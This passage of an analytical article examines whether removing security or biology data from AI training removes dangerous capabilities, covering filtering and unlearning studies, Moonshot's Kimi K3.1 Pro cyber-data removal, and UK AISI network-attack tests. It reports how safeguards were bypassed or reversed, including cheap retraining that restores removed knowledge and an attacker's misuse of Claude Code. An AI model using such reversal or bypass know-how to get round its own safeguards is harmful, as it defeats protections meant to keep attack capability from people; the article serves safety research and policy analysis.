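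Developers can also repair safeguards. After Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's protections, Anthropic redeployed the model with a new classifier. Anthropic could still loosen the restrictions in later versions when they blocked too much harmless work.

Bans work more slowly than refusals and classifiers, which can stop an attack before it starts. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) retells a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, in which one person used Claude Code against 17 organisations over about three months. The attacker stole bank details and medical records, and some of the ransom demands exceeded half a million dollars. Anthropic disrupted the attacker only after much of the harm was done. SmarterArticles concludes that virtually every current safeguard is reactive, which is a fair description of bans but not of refusals or classifiers. A banned attacker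 may also open another account or move to another model. Still, Anthropic could find this attacker and cut off access, which the developer of a downloaded model could not have done.

Unlearning is more useful when the provider hosts the model. Li and colleagues designed CUT for closed models and suggested that a provider could apply it after a customer's own training, so that this training could not restore the removed knowledge. They also proposed giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved security professionals the original. This is close to the verified access that Anthropic and OpenAI now offer, and both approaches disadvantage defenders without approval.

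Classifiers outside the model help in a similar way. An attacker then has to get past the classifier as well as the learned refusal. O'Brien and colleagues note that classifiers can greatly reduce the success of attacks on a hosted model, though they are unlikely to stop all of them. These advantages last only while the developer controls the weights. Once the developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them, only what the model never learned is still hard to recover.

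## When does leaving data out of training remove a capability?

Leaving data out of training works best on specific facts that a model can't infer from the rest of its training and a user can't easily supply later. Much of biology and medicine fits that description, and researchers have removed a good deal of both from small models with little effect on unrelated subjects. Hacking fits it less well, because much of it is ordinary programming and debugging used for a different purpose, and an agent can look up many of the facts it never learned. The direct evidence on security data is also thin. The closest controlled experiment measured how well models predict the text of security papers and didn't test whether they can break into systems.

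### Building a filter

A developer who wants a model without some body of knowledge works through these steps:

1. Define the target, for example knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon.
2. Collect examples of text inside and outside the target, and train a classifier to tell them apart.
3. Run the classifier over the whole training set, so that every document gets a score.
4. Choose a threshold and remove every document that scores above it.
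5. Train a new model from scratch on the rest.
6. Compare it with a model trained on everything, using tests of the target, of neighbouring subjects and of general ability.

How much useful knowledge a model loses depends largely on how broadly the developer defines the data to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a weak filter, which removes only articles classified as biology, with a strict one that also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science. A developer filtering security data could similarly remove only attack guides, or also remove material on networks and operating systems.

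A classifier that does well in testing may still make a bad filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways Anthropic tried to identify text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they had Claude write some. The best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, which combines how much of the harmful text a classifier catches with how often the text it flags is harmful.

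Running Sonnet over the whole training set would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used a much smaller model that scored 0.94. They also tried a two-step filter that used both models. A model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than one trained on everything. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

A high classifier threshold removes only the documents rated most likely to be harmful, so the model keeps most of its useful knowledge but also learns from the harmful documents that remain. Lowering the threshold removes more of those documents, along with more harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested settings that filtered between 3% and 50% of the training text. Stricter filtering made their models worse at medicine, the subject they wanted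 to remove, but also somewhat worse at everything else. The trade-off improved in larger models, which could learn the useful subjects from the remaining text.

### From 33.7% to 30.8%

At a threshold of 0.939, Anthropic's filter lowered a model's score on WMDP's multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above guessing, which gives 25%:

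(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's advantage over guessing was one-third smaller than the unfiltered model's, a difference of about three correct answers per 100 questions. Comparing scores with guessing is a fair way to score a multiple-choice test, but it makes a small change sound large when the unfiltered model scored only slightly above guessing. Each score also has a margin of 0.4 points. If those are standard errors, the one-third reduction could easily be anything from 28% to 39%.

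The filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, prose or code, but most of the model's limited knowledge of the filtered subject remained. Chen and colleagues left to future work the question of whether further training would restore what was lost.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues did run that test in *Deep Ignorance*, on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted to remove knowledge of dual-use biology, such as how to modify viruses. Their strictest filter was simpler than Anthropic's. It removed every training document that contained at least two keywords from a list that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. This removed 8.42% of the documents in general pretraining and 9.36% in mid-training. In a less strict version, a classifier reviewed the flagged mid-training documents and cleared nearly half of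 them, which suggests that much of the text caught by the keyword rule was harmless.

When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on what they had missed, for 10,000 steps on 305 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) from the same scientific documents. The models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered model, according to a LessWrong summary by the lead author, O'Brien (2026). Training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge to the filtered models. The same training quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

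Ten thousand steps is still not much of an obstacle. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in chip time. The estimate assumes that the 17 hours O'Brien and colleagues reported, on two chips, covered four runs. If they covered only one, it would cost about $170 at the same prices. The paper describes the $50 as the price of reversing the safeguard, which overstates the result, because the run restored only part of the knowledge. But an attacker who could afford one run could probably afford several more.

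O'Brien and colleagues accept this, and expect good training material to be harder to get than chips. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous biological material might be even harder to assemble.

Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict protein sequences. The models became worse at viral proteins and stayed about as good at others, and the effect grew with model size. But viral sequences are public, and training on them restored the lost performance even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, for about $80. Predicting proteins is very different from hacking, but many exploits and descriptions of known vulnerabilities are public too, so an attacker retraining a model on security data might not face the shortage that O'Brien and colleagues expect in biology.

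### What a 7,000-fold slowdown measures

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole page, even if only one paragraph matters. Small fragments scattered across many pages can together teach a model a capability. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from French phrases in English pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents.

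The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small can't do anything dangerous. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. With loss masking, the model received those tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. Removal, the stricter method, also replaced them with a placeholder, so they were never part of the model's input.

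To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford asked how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

slowdown = *C* / *C*₀(*L*)

Here *C* is the computing power used to train the filtered model, *L* is its *loss* on medical papers (a measure of how badly it predicts their text), and *C*₀(*L*) is the computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For the largest model, removing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, which means the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing documents gave a slowdown of about 30.

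A 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean the model had 7,000 times less medical knowledge. Loss falls slowly as computing power grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in computing power. For example, if loss were proportional to *C* to the power of −0.05, where *C* is computing power, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss about 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown to a loss about 19% higher.

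The exact figure of 7,000 also seems to rest on extrapolation. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to model size, so computing power grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Their largest model therefore used about 900 times as much computing power as their smallest. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's computing power would be smaller than any they trained.

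Tests of the models' abilities are easier to interpret. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly but did not lower scores in other subjects. The models also answered common health questions in their own words, and Claude judged the answers. Token filtering made them 10 or 20 times less correct (the paper gives both figures). One filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

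### How fast a subject comes back

Rathi and Radford also retrained their models on medical papers until the models matched the unfiltered model's loss. At the largest size, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning method RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. In *Deep Ignorance*, document filtering had a much larger advantage over later protections, at more than tenfold.

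*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the comparison and added a new method. This method filters out medical documents, then uses the most medical of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting those documents. The table gives results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The first three columns show how much each method raised the loss on questions compared with an unfiltered model, so a higher number means the model has less knowledge.

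| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

Neighbouring knowledge declined much more than general knowledge. With either kind of filtering alone, the loss on biology rose about a third as much as the loss on medicine. With DETER, it rose only about a seventh as much, and undoing DETER took 20 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering.

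All the numbers in the last column are small, though. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text these models trained on. A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, could undo document filtering here, while 305 million could not in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments used models of different sizes and also measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a model needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, which had trained on web pages and had little practice with such papers. A model may close much of that gap by learning the papers' format and vocabulary, without learning many facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of the facts. A developer that reports only how fast text loss recovers may therefore make a filter look weaker than it is.

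### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

A model with no medical knowledge may still answer medical questions, as the model in the bone cyst example did. Some earlier researchers found that models must be trained on toxic text to recognise and refuse it, so filtering it out might make refusals harder to teach.

Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then giving them new examples of both. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

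Rathi and Radford think the successful model's task was easy because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, it should do poorly at making distinctions within the missing subject, and they found some evidence of this. Simple classifiers using the filtered models' activations did poorly at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease.

That weakness could matter in security, where a developer may want a model to refuse to write ransomware but help an analyst understand how it works. A model that had learned almost nothing about malware might be able to refuse all requests about it but not tell these two apart. Rathi and Radford did not test this, but they say that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where the developer mainly wants to control how a model behaves.

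### Removing security papers does not remove hacking

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a controlled test on security data in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models on web pages, program code and general scientific papers, and chose four subjects to add or leave out: virology, nuclear physics, the programming language Lisp, and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity data was papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems.

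The researchers were mainly testing GRAM, an alternative to filtering that concentrates each subject in a separate part of the model, which the developer can switch off. A company could then serve both the public and approved defenders with one model instead of training a filtered one and an unfiltered one. GRAM closely matched filtering in most of their tests. Both methods made models worse at the removed subjects while leaving general performance nearly intact, and the effect grew with model size, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

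The effect was modest in small models. Roland and colleagues measure it as a *compute ratio*, where 0.6 means that a model predicts a subject as well as the unfiltered model would after 60% of its training. In one comparison with 200 million parameters, a model that had never trained on the removed subjects still reached 0.61 on them. It had evidently learned much of what it needed to predict those papers from general text and code. The main results average the removed subjects together, so the ratio for cybersecurity alone may have been higher or lower.

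Missing labels weakened filtering further. When the researchers hid half the labels, unlabelled papers on the subjects they meant to remove stayed in the training data, and the filtered model reached 0.85. Labelling could be a serious problem for security data, because attack techniques appear in bug reports, administrators' forums and code comments as well as in papers about attacks.

The experiment shows that filtering can make a model worse at predicting security papers, but not that it makes a model worse at hacking, because the researchers set no hacking tasks and left general code in the training data. Roland and colleagues warn that perhaps no method can cleanly separate an unwanted ability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily.

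There are good reasons to expect hacking skills to overlap with ordinary programming skills. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but works poorly on general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Hacking involves some precise knowledge that a filter could plausibly remove, such as a device's default password or the steps of a known exploit. But it also involves skills that a model can learn from enormous amounts of ordinary code.

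A model could learn from programming manuals, crash reports and routine bug fixes how mishandled errors lead to a memory bug like the 2016 one in PHP. Programmers need the same knowledge to repair such a bug, so a filter strict enough to remove that knowledge would also make the model worse at repairs. Turning the bug into a working exploit takes more specialised knowledge, and filtering might have more effect there.

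This argument rests on how the work is done, not on an experiment. None of these researchers removed security material from a model's training data, kept the rest of the code, and then asked the model to find or exploit a flaw. Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro is closer to that test, but the company was reporting on its own product. O'Brien has said it is an open question whether a filter can remove offensive cyber knowledge without harming a model's ability at other software engineering. He thought doing so was "plausibly difficult", but added that he had once thought the same about biology.

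A commenter in *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a LessWrong discussion, notes that leaving all code out of training would remove a model's cyber capability. Few customers would want such a model, since programming is one of the main things people pay these models to do.

Later training might also restore some of what a filter removed. Developers let models practise programming by trial and error, and a model that gets better at debugging this way may also get better at finding exploitable bugs, without reading anything about exploits. Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation they achieved. Rathi and Radford raise the related problem that their classifier detects text *about* a subject, but some text may build an ability without mentioning the subject.

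### Looking up the missing facts

A model can use facts it never learned if they are in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, models trained on filtered data and models trained on unfiltered data both did well. Circuit breaking compensated for this weakness in filtering by stopping models from using the abstract. But every defence failed when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstract.

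The test was much easier than hacking because each abstract contained the answer. It shows that a filtered model can use a fact it has just read, but not that an agent could piece together an attack from dozens of web pages. That would depend largely on the agent's ability to program, run tests and learn from errors, which a filter aimed at security text is supposed to leave intact.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues were not very worried about attackers giving a model a search tool. They reasoned that such an attacker could also use the tool directly, so the model would add little. O'Brien now thinks this reasoning relied too much on the chatbots of the time. He writes that he can already program but still benefits enormously from agents that run his experiments around the clock. An attacker who knows where to find published exploits might similarly benefit from an agent that reads and tries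 them all night. O'Brien concludes that "data filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight safety", and worries that his own paper was too optimistic.

Leaving data out may become less effective as models improve. Rathi and Radford suggest that a very capable model might learn a missing skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from a handful it finds with a search tool. The largest model in these published filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether this happens in models as large as today's leading ones.

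Filtering would still have some value in a hosted service. Rathi and Radford point out that a model has to work through an unfamiliar subject at length, which gives the developer's classifiers more text in which to spot misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give trusted users a database of the missing knowledge and keep it from everyone else. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on either measure, because whoever downloads the model decides what text it is given.

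## What did removing cyberattack data do to Kimi K3.1 Pro?

Removing the data made the model somewhat worse at writing exploits, though it was still far better than its predecessor. On a test built by Moonshot, the developer, the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks, while a version trained without the removal solved 90.5%. That gap may amount to only two tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the released model attacked simulated company networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to a small group of partners in June.

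Moonshot's comparison is nonetheless the most direct evidence so far of how leaving security data out of training affects a model. Unlike the earlier filtering experiments, it used a leading model and had both versions try to exploit real software.

### Where the hacking skill came from

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and promised to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 post-trained with substantially more computing power. The extra training included *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

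The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as Moonshot increased this training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier adds that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That description is generous, because the training included security tasks, though they may have been a small part of a large collection.

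For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from mid-training and the security tasks from reinforcement learning, but kept ordinary programming and debugging tasks. It is less clear how much it removed, because the sources describe the material differently. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, describes material on finding vulnerabilities and on offensive operations. Maier refers more broadly to "security-related data", which could include a good deal that only defenders use.

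This removal covered security tasks as well as text, so it went further than the experiments in biology and medicine, where researchers removed only text. Text about exploits teaches a model facts, but hacking also takes a lot of practice, which a model gets from security tasks. The removal was less thorough in pretraining. Maier's account mentions no filtering of the general pretraining that K3.1 Pro shares with K3, and K3 could already exploit some software. The comparison therefore shows the effect of leaving security data out of the later stages of training. A model that had never seen any security data might do much worse.

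### How the exploit test works

Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test called xdev-bench-hard. Its tasks reproduce real, recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the core of the Linux operating system, the mail server Exim, and Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. Each task works as follows:

1. The model receives the program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint.
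2. It writes an exploit, which has to work with the software's protections against exploits switched on.
3. The exploit must achieve *arbitrary code execution*, meaning that it makes the program run whatever instructions the attacker chooses.
4. The model uses that control to retrieve a hidden string, which proves that the exploit worked.

A task counts as solved if the model succeeds within three attempts. According to Antipov, the test has no strict limit on time or on how much text the model generates.

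This is much closer to real hacking than answering multiple-choice questions or predicting the text of security papers. It is still easier than attacking an unfamiliar target, because the model is told that a flaw exists and gets a hint about it. As Antipov points out, a score of 81% doesn't mean that Kimi could break into eight out of ten programs chosen at random.

In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reported Moonshot's scores for K3, both versions of K3.1 Pro, and V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol solved every task.

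| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 21 |

### A difference of perhaps two tasks

Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, and doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%. Both descriptions are accurate, but the doubled failure rate makes the effect sound much larger.

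Allowing three attempts also makes the gap look smaller than it would be on a single try. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on one attempt would solve 1 − (1 − *p*)³ of the tasks. The scores would then correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 13% for K3, 54% for K3.1 Pro without the removal, and 43% for the released version. By that measure, the removal cancelled more than a quarter of the gain over K3. An attacker would need about 2.4 attempts per working exploit instead of 1.8, which is a minor obstacle. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are only an illustration.

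A bigger uncertainty is the number of tasks. Antipov, Maier and Constantin don't give it, but it can be partly inferred from the scores. All five are multiples of 1/21, allowing for rounding. If each score is the share of tasks solved and the test had fewer than 200 tasks, the number of tasks must be a multiple of 21. The most likely number is 21, because on a 42-task test all four models that scored below 100% would have had to solve an even number of tasks, which would happen by chance about one time in sixteen.

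If this inference is right, the unfiltered version solved 19 tasks and the released version solved 17. Luck could easily produce a gap of two tasks. If the versions had different results on only two tasks and the removal had no effect, there was a one-in-four chance that the unfiltered version would be the one to solve both. If they had different results on more tasks, the chance of a gap this large was slightly higher.

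Removing the data probably had some effect, since less practice at a skill should make a model worse at it. But this test is too small to show whether the true effect is close to zero or twice what Moonshot reported. Running each version many more times on the same tasks would reduce the uncertainty. Adding more tasks would reduce it more, because a model may have quirks that affect a few tasks however often it attempts them.

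The drop may also overstate how much skill the model lost. The flaws were already public, so the unfiltered version might have trained on articles explaining some of them. If so, part of the drop came from losing the answers to particular tasks. Testing on flaws that became public only after both versions had finished training would avoid this problem.

Moonshot says that removing the cyberattack data preserved the model's general programming ability. The released model does program well. By Moonshot's figures, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and just behind Claude Opus 5.5. But to show that the removal did not reduce that ability, Moonshot would also have to give the unfiltered version's score, and the accounts of the release compare the two versions only on exploits.

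### Why most of the skill survived

Moonshot's explanation is that when a model gets better at general skills such as programming, finding bugs and carrying out long sequences of actions, it also gets better at security tasks, even if the developer has stopped training it on them.

The scores fit this explanation. Moonshot left the security data out of K3.1 Pro's later training, and the model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, that also fit it. K3 scored 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and K3.1 Pro scored 67%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the score rose only from 47% to 52%. So the new model mostly improved at long technical jobs, in which it has to run something, see it fail and try again, much as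 exploit writers do.

The Decoder, a German technology news site, has suggested a different reason for K3's low starting point. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few examples of hacking. K3 might then have learned to program well without learning to write exploits. If so, the accidental lack of security data would have had a large effect on K3, and programming skill would lead to hacking skill less automatically than Moonshot believes.

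Missing training data and a general weakness at long technical tasks may both have contributed to K3's weak hacking. The Decoder suggested missing data because K3 had strong results on general benchmarks. But K3 scored 13% on Terminal-Bench, which suggests that it was also poor at long technical tasks unrelated to attacks, and this alone could explain its weak hacking.

Comparing Moonshot's two versions doesn't show where the remaining exploit skill came from either. It could have come from general programming practice, from K3's earlier training, or from security material that the filter missed. Moonshot could test its explanation, that general programming skill matters most, by training a third version with the security data but much less general programming practice. If the explanation is right, that version should do worse at exploits than the released one.

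### What outside testers found

Outside testers have only the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they can measure how good it is at cyberattacks, but not how much better it would have been if the cyberattack data had been left in its training data.

The earlier K3 had looked weak beside leading US models. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported tests run jointly by UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine to measure how far a model gets towards a complete exploit. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, scored 24%. Leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

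K3's scores of 32% on ExploitBench and 33.3% on Moonshot's test aren't comparable. ExploitBench measures progress through several stages, and K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of its 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. Moonshot's test requires arbitrary code execution, and K3 achieved it on a third of the tasks. Moonshot's tasks were therefore much easier for K3 to finish, perhaps because V8 is a harder target or because the hint and the three attempts helped. A score of 81% on Moonshot's test doesn't show that K3.1 Pro could write a complete exploit for V8.

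The two institutes also ran K3 on The Last Ones, the 32-step range. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the range once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

K3.1 Pro scored far higher than K3 on two Artificial Analysis tests, even with the security data removed. The score rose from 58% to 95% on the company's version of CyberGym and from 41% to 64% on its Cyber Index. The Cyber Index result put K3.1 Pro ahead of its main open-weight rival, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, whose October version scored 57%. The order was reversed in Moonshot's own test, so whether the removal left K3.1 Pro stronger or weaker at hacking than its rival depends on the test.

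AISI's December tests are the most informative about whole attacks. They used three ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones and compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same software for running agents and the same hacking tools, and had no internet access. It also reports that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi as released.

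The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus on every machine. The model starts inside it and has to complete a 23-step attack. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside with no passwords and can reach only one deliberately vulnerable website. The machines inside have up-to-date software. The third range, Zero Energy, is the hardest.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
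|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; reached step 20 on average | Completed 2 of 10 attempts; reached step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | Completed 1 of 10 attempts | Completed none of 10; reached step 21 at best |
| Zero Energy | Completed none of 12 attempts | Completed none of 12 attempts |

The two models' similar results on every range are reasonable evidence that they are roughly equal at this kind of work, but don't show that Kimi is the better attacker. Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts on Doing Life, so its true success rate there could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and AISI warns that its tests could have missed modest differences between the models. No human or automated defenders responded to the attacks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking,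 UK tests find*, quotes AISI's caution that neither Doing Life range necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network.

AISI did not test exploit development. Moonshot's test measures whether a model can turn a flaw into a working exploit, while the ranges mainly measure whether it can move through a network and choose the next step. Removing the data could have weakened exploit writing with little effect on those other skills. Running the unfiltered version on the same ranges would show whether those skills changed, but only Moonshot has that version.

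Each successful attack cost about $42 in model usage fees, but an attacker would also pay for the runs that failed. If failed runs cost the same, one success would cost about $140 in total on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Failed runs may well have cost more, because a stuck model can keep working until it reaches its limit of 200 million tokens. Even so, the fees are low compared with the cost of hiring a skilled person to do the same work.

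AISI also reported that Kimi "did not refuse any of our cyber tasks", so the testers didn't need to jailbreak or modify it. This is unsurprising, because data filtering makes a model less able to do the tasks but doesn't teach it to refuse them. Defenders and attackers who give Kimi similar work are therefore both unlikely to meet the refusals that Hugging Face met.

### A limit that depends on other companies' models

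Moonshot says it removed the data because it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). In support, according to Maier, Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

Read literally, the principle did not require the removal. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every task on Moonshot's test, so even the unfiltered K3.1 Pro, at 90.5%, would not have extended the frontier. Constantin describes the aim differently, as not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By that standard, the removal made a difference, at least on Moonshot's test, because K3.1 Pro would otherwise have scored above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash instead of below it. If the test had 21 tasks, the two models were one task apart with or without the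 removal.

The principle of staying behind closed models sets no fixed limit on hacking ability. Whenever closed models get better at hacking, Moonshot can publish stronger weights and still be behind them. The comparison also leaves out the restrictions on closed models, which keep most people from using the full ability that the tests measure, while anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets all of its ability. A model can therefore stay behind the frontier in tests and still give attackers more ability than they had before.

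Moonshot argues that publishing open-weight models lets more organisations check their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review, and that the capability should spread gradually. Maier calls this argument serious and openly made, but notes that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models because it rests on a private test.

Moonshot may have had other reasons for restraint. A week before the release, China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, citing the danger to critical infrastructure. The timing doesn't show that the proposal influenced Moonshot, which must have planned its training runs well before then.

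### Could further training restore the skill?

Moonshot's published comparison covers only the model as released. Antipov notes that nobody knows how hard it would be for someone with the weights to restore, through further training, the cyberattack capability that Moonshot tried to weaken. Moonshot also provided no independent evidence that its method would withstand such training.

OpenAI had run this kind of check on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, its researchers trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges to make it as good at hacking as they could, then compared it with other open and closed models. A developer that does this learns roughly how good at hacking a capable attacker could make the model, which matters more than how the model behaves at release.

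The size of K3.1 Pro would deter some attackers from retraining it. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as each model retrained in *Deep Ignorance*. Holding the model in memory takes many high-end chips. But K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token, about 15 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. If computing costs rose in proportion to the parameters used per token, a retraining run that cost $50 to $170 in that paper would cost about $750 to $2,600. Dividing the model among many machines would add to that, perhaps a great deal. Training on hacking tasks would also cost more than training on text, because the model has to work through every attempt. A criminal group or a government could probably still afford it.

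Most attackers would have little reason to train the lost capability back into K3.1 Pro. Removing the data lowered its score on Moonshot's test by 9.5 percentage points, and an attacker could make up for some of that by trying again or by using DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The more serious possibility is that someone trains K3.1 Pro well past the unfiltered version's 90.5%, since removing the data doesn't limit how much the model can learn later.

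Moonshot is in a good position to test how hard it would be to restore the model's cyberattack skill, because it has both the tasks it removed and the unfiltered version. It could retrain the released model on those tasks and record how much practice it needed to match the unfiltered version. The more practice it needed, the more of an obstacle the removal would be, though only to restoring the part of the skill that Moonshot managed to remove.

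## What do defenders lose when a model has seen less security data?

Defenders probably lose most on work that needs specialised facts and formats, such as writing detection rules, and least on work that is mostly programming, such as patching. Nobody appears to have measured the loss directly. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who gave models extra security data and tested for improvement. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison, in which one added stage of training on security text raised a small model's average score on security tests from 57.6% to 62.4%.

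### Five billion tokens of security text

In April 2025, Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B with extra training on security. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, *continued pretraining*. Cisco's team kept training the finished base model to predict text, using only text about security. They collected more than four terabytes of web pages and files and kept about 0.6% of it, or 5.1 billion tokens. They gave extra weight to good material on attackers' tactics and techniques.

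Most of the tests were multiple-choice. In one of the others, the model had to read an entry from CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and name the type of weakness behind it. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Llama 3.1-8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-intelligence questions (CTIBench) | 62.3 | 66.2 | 67.8 |
| Matching a flaw to its type (CTIBench) | 63.0 | 72.0 | 70.9 |
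| Security questions (CyberMetric) | 84.8 | 84.8 | 91.8 |
| Security questions (SecBench) | 73.5 | 72.3 | 83.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.7 | 59.3 | not reported |

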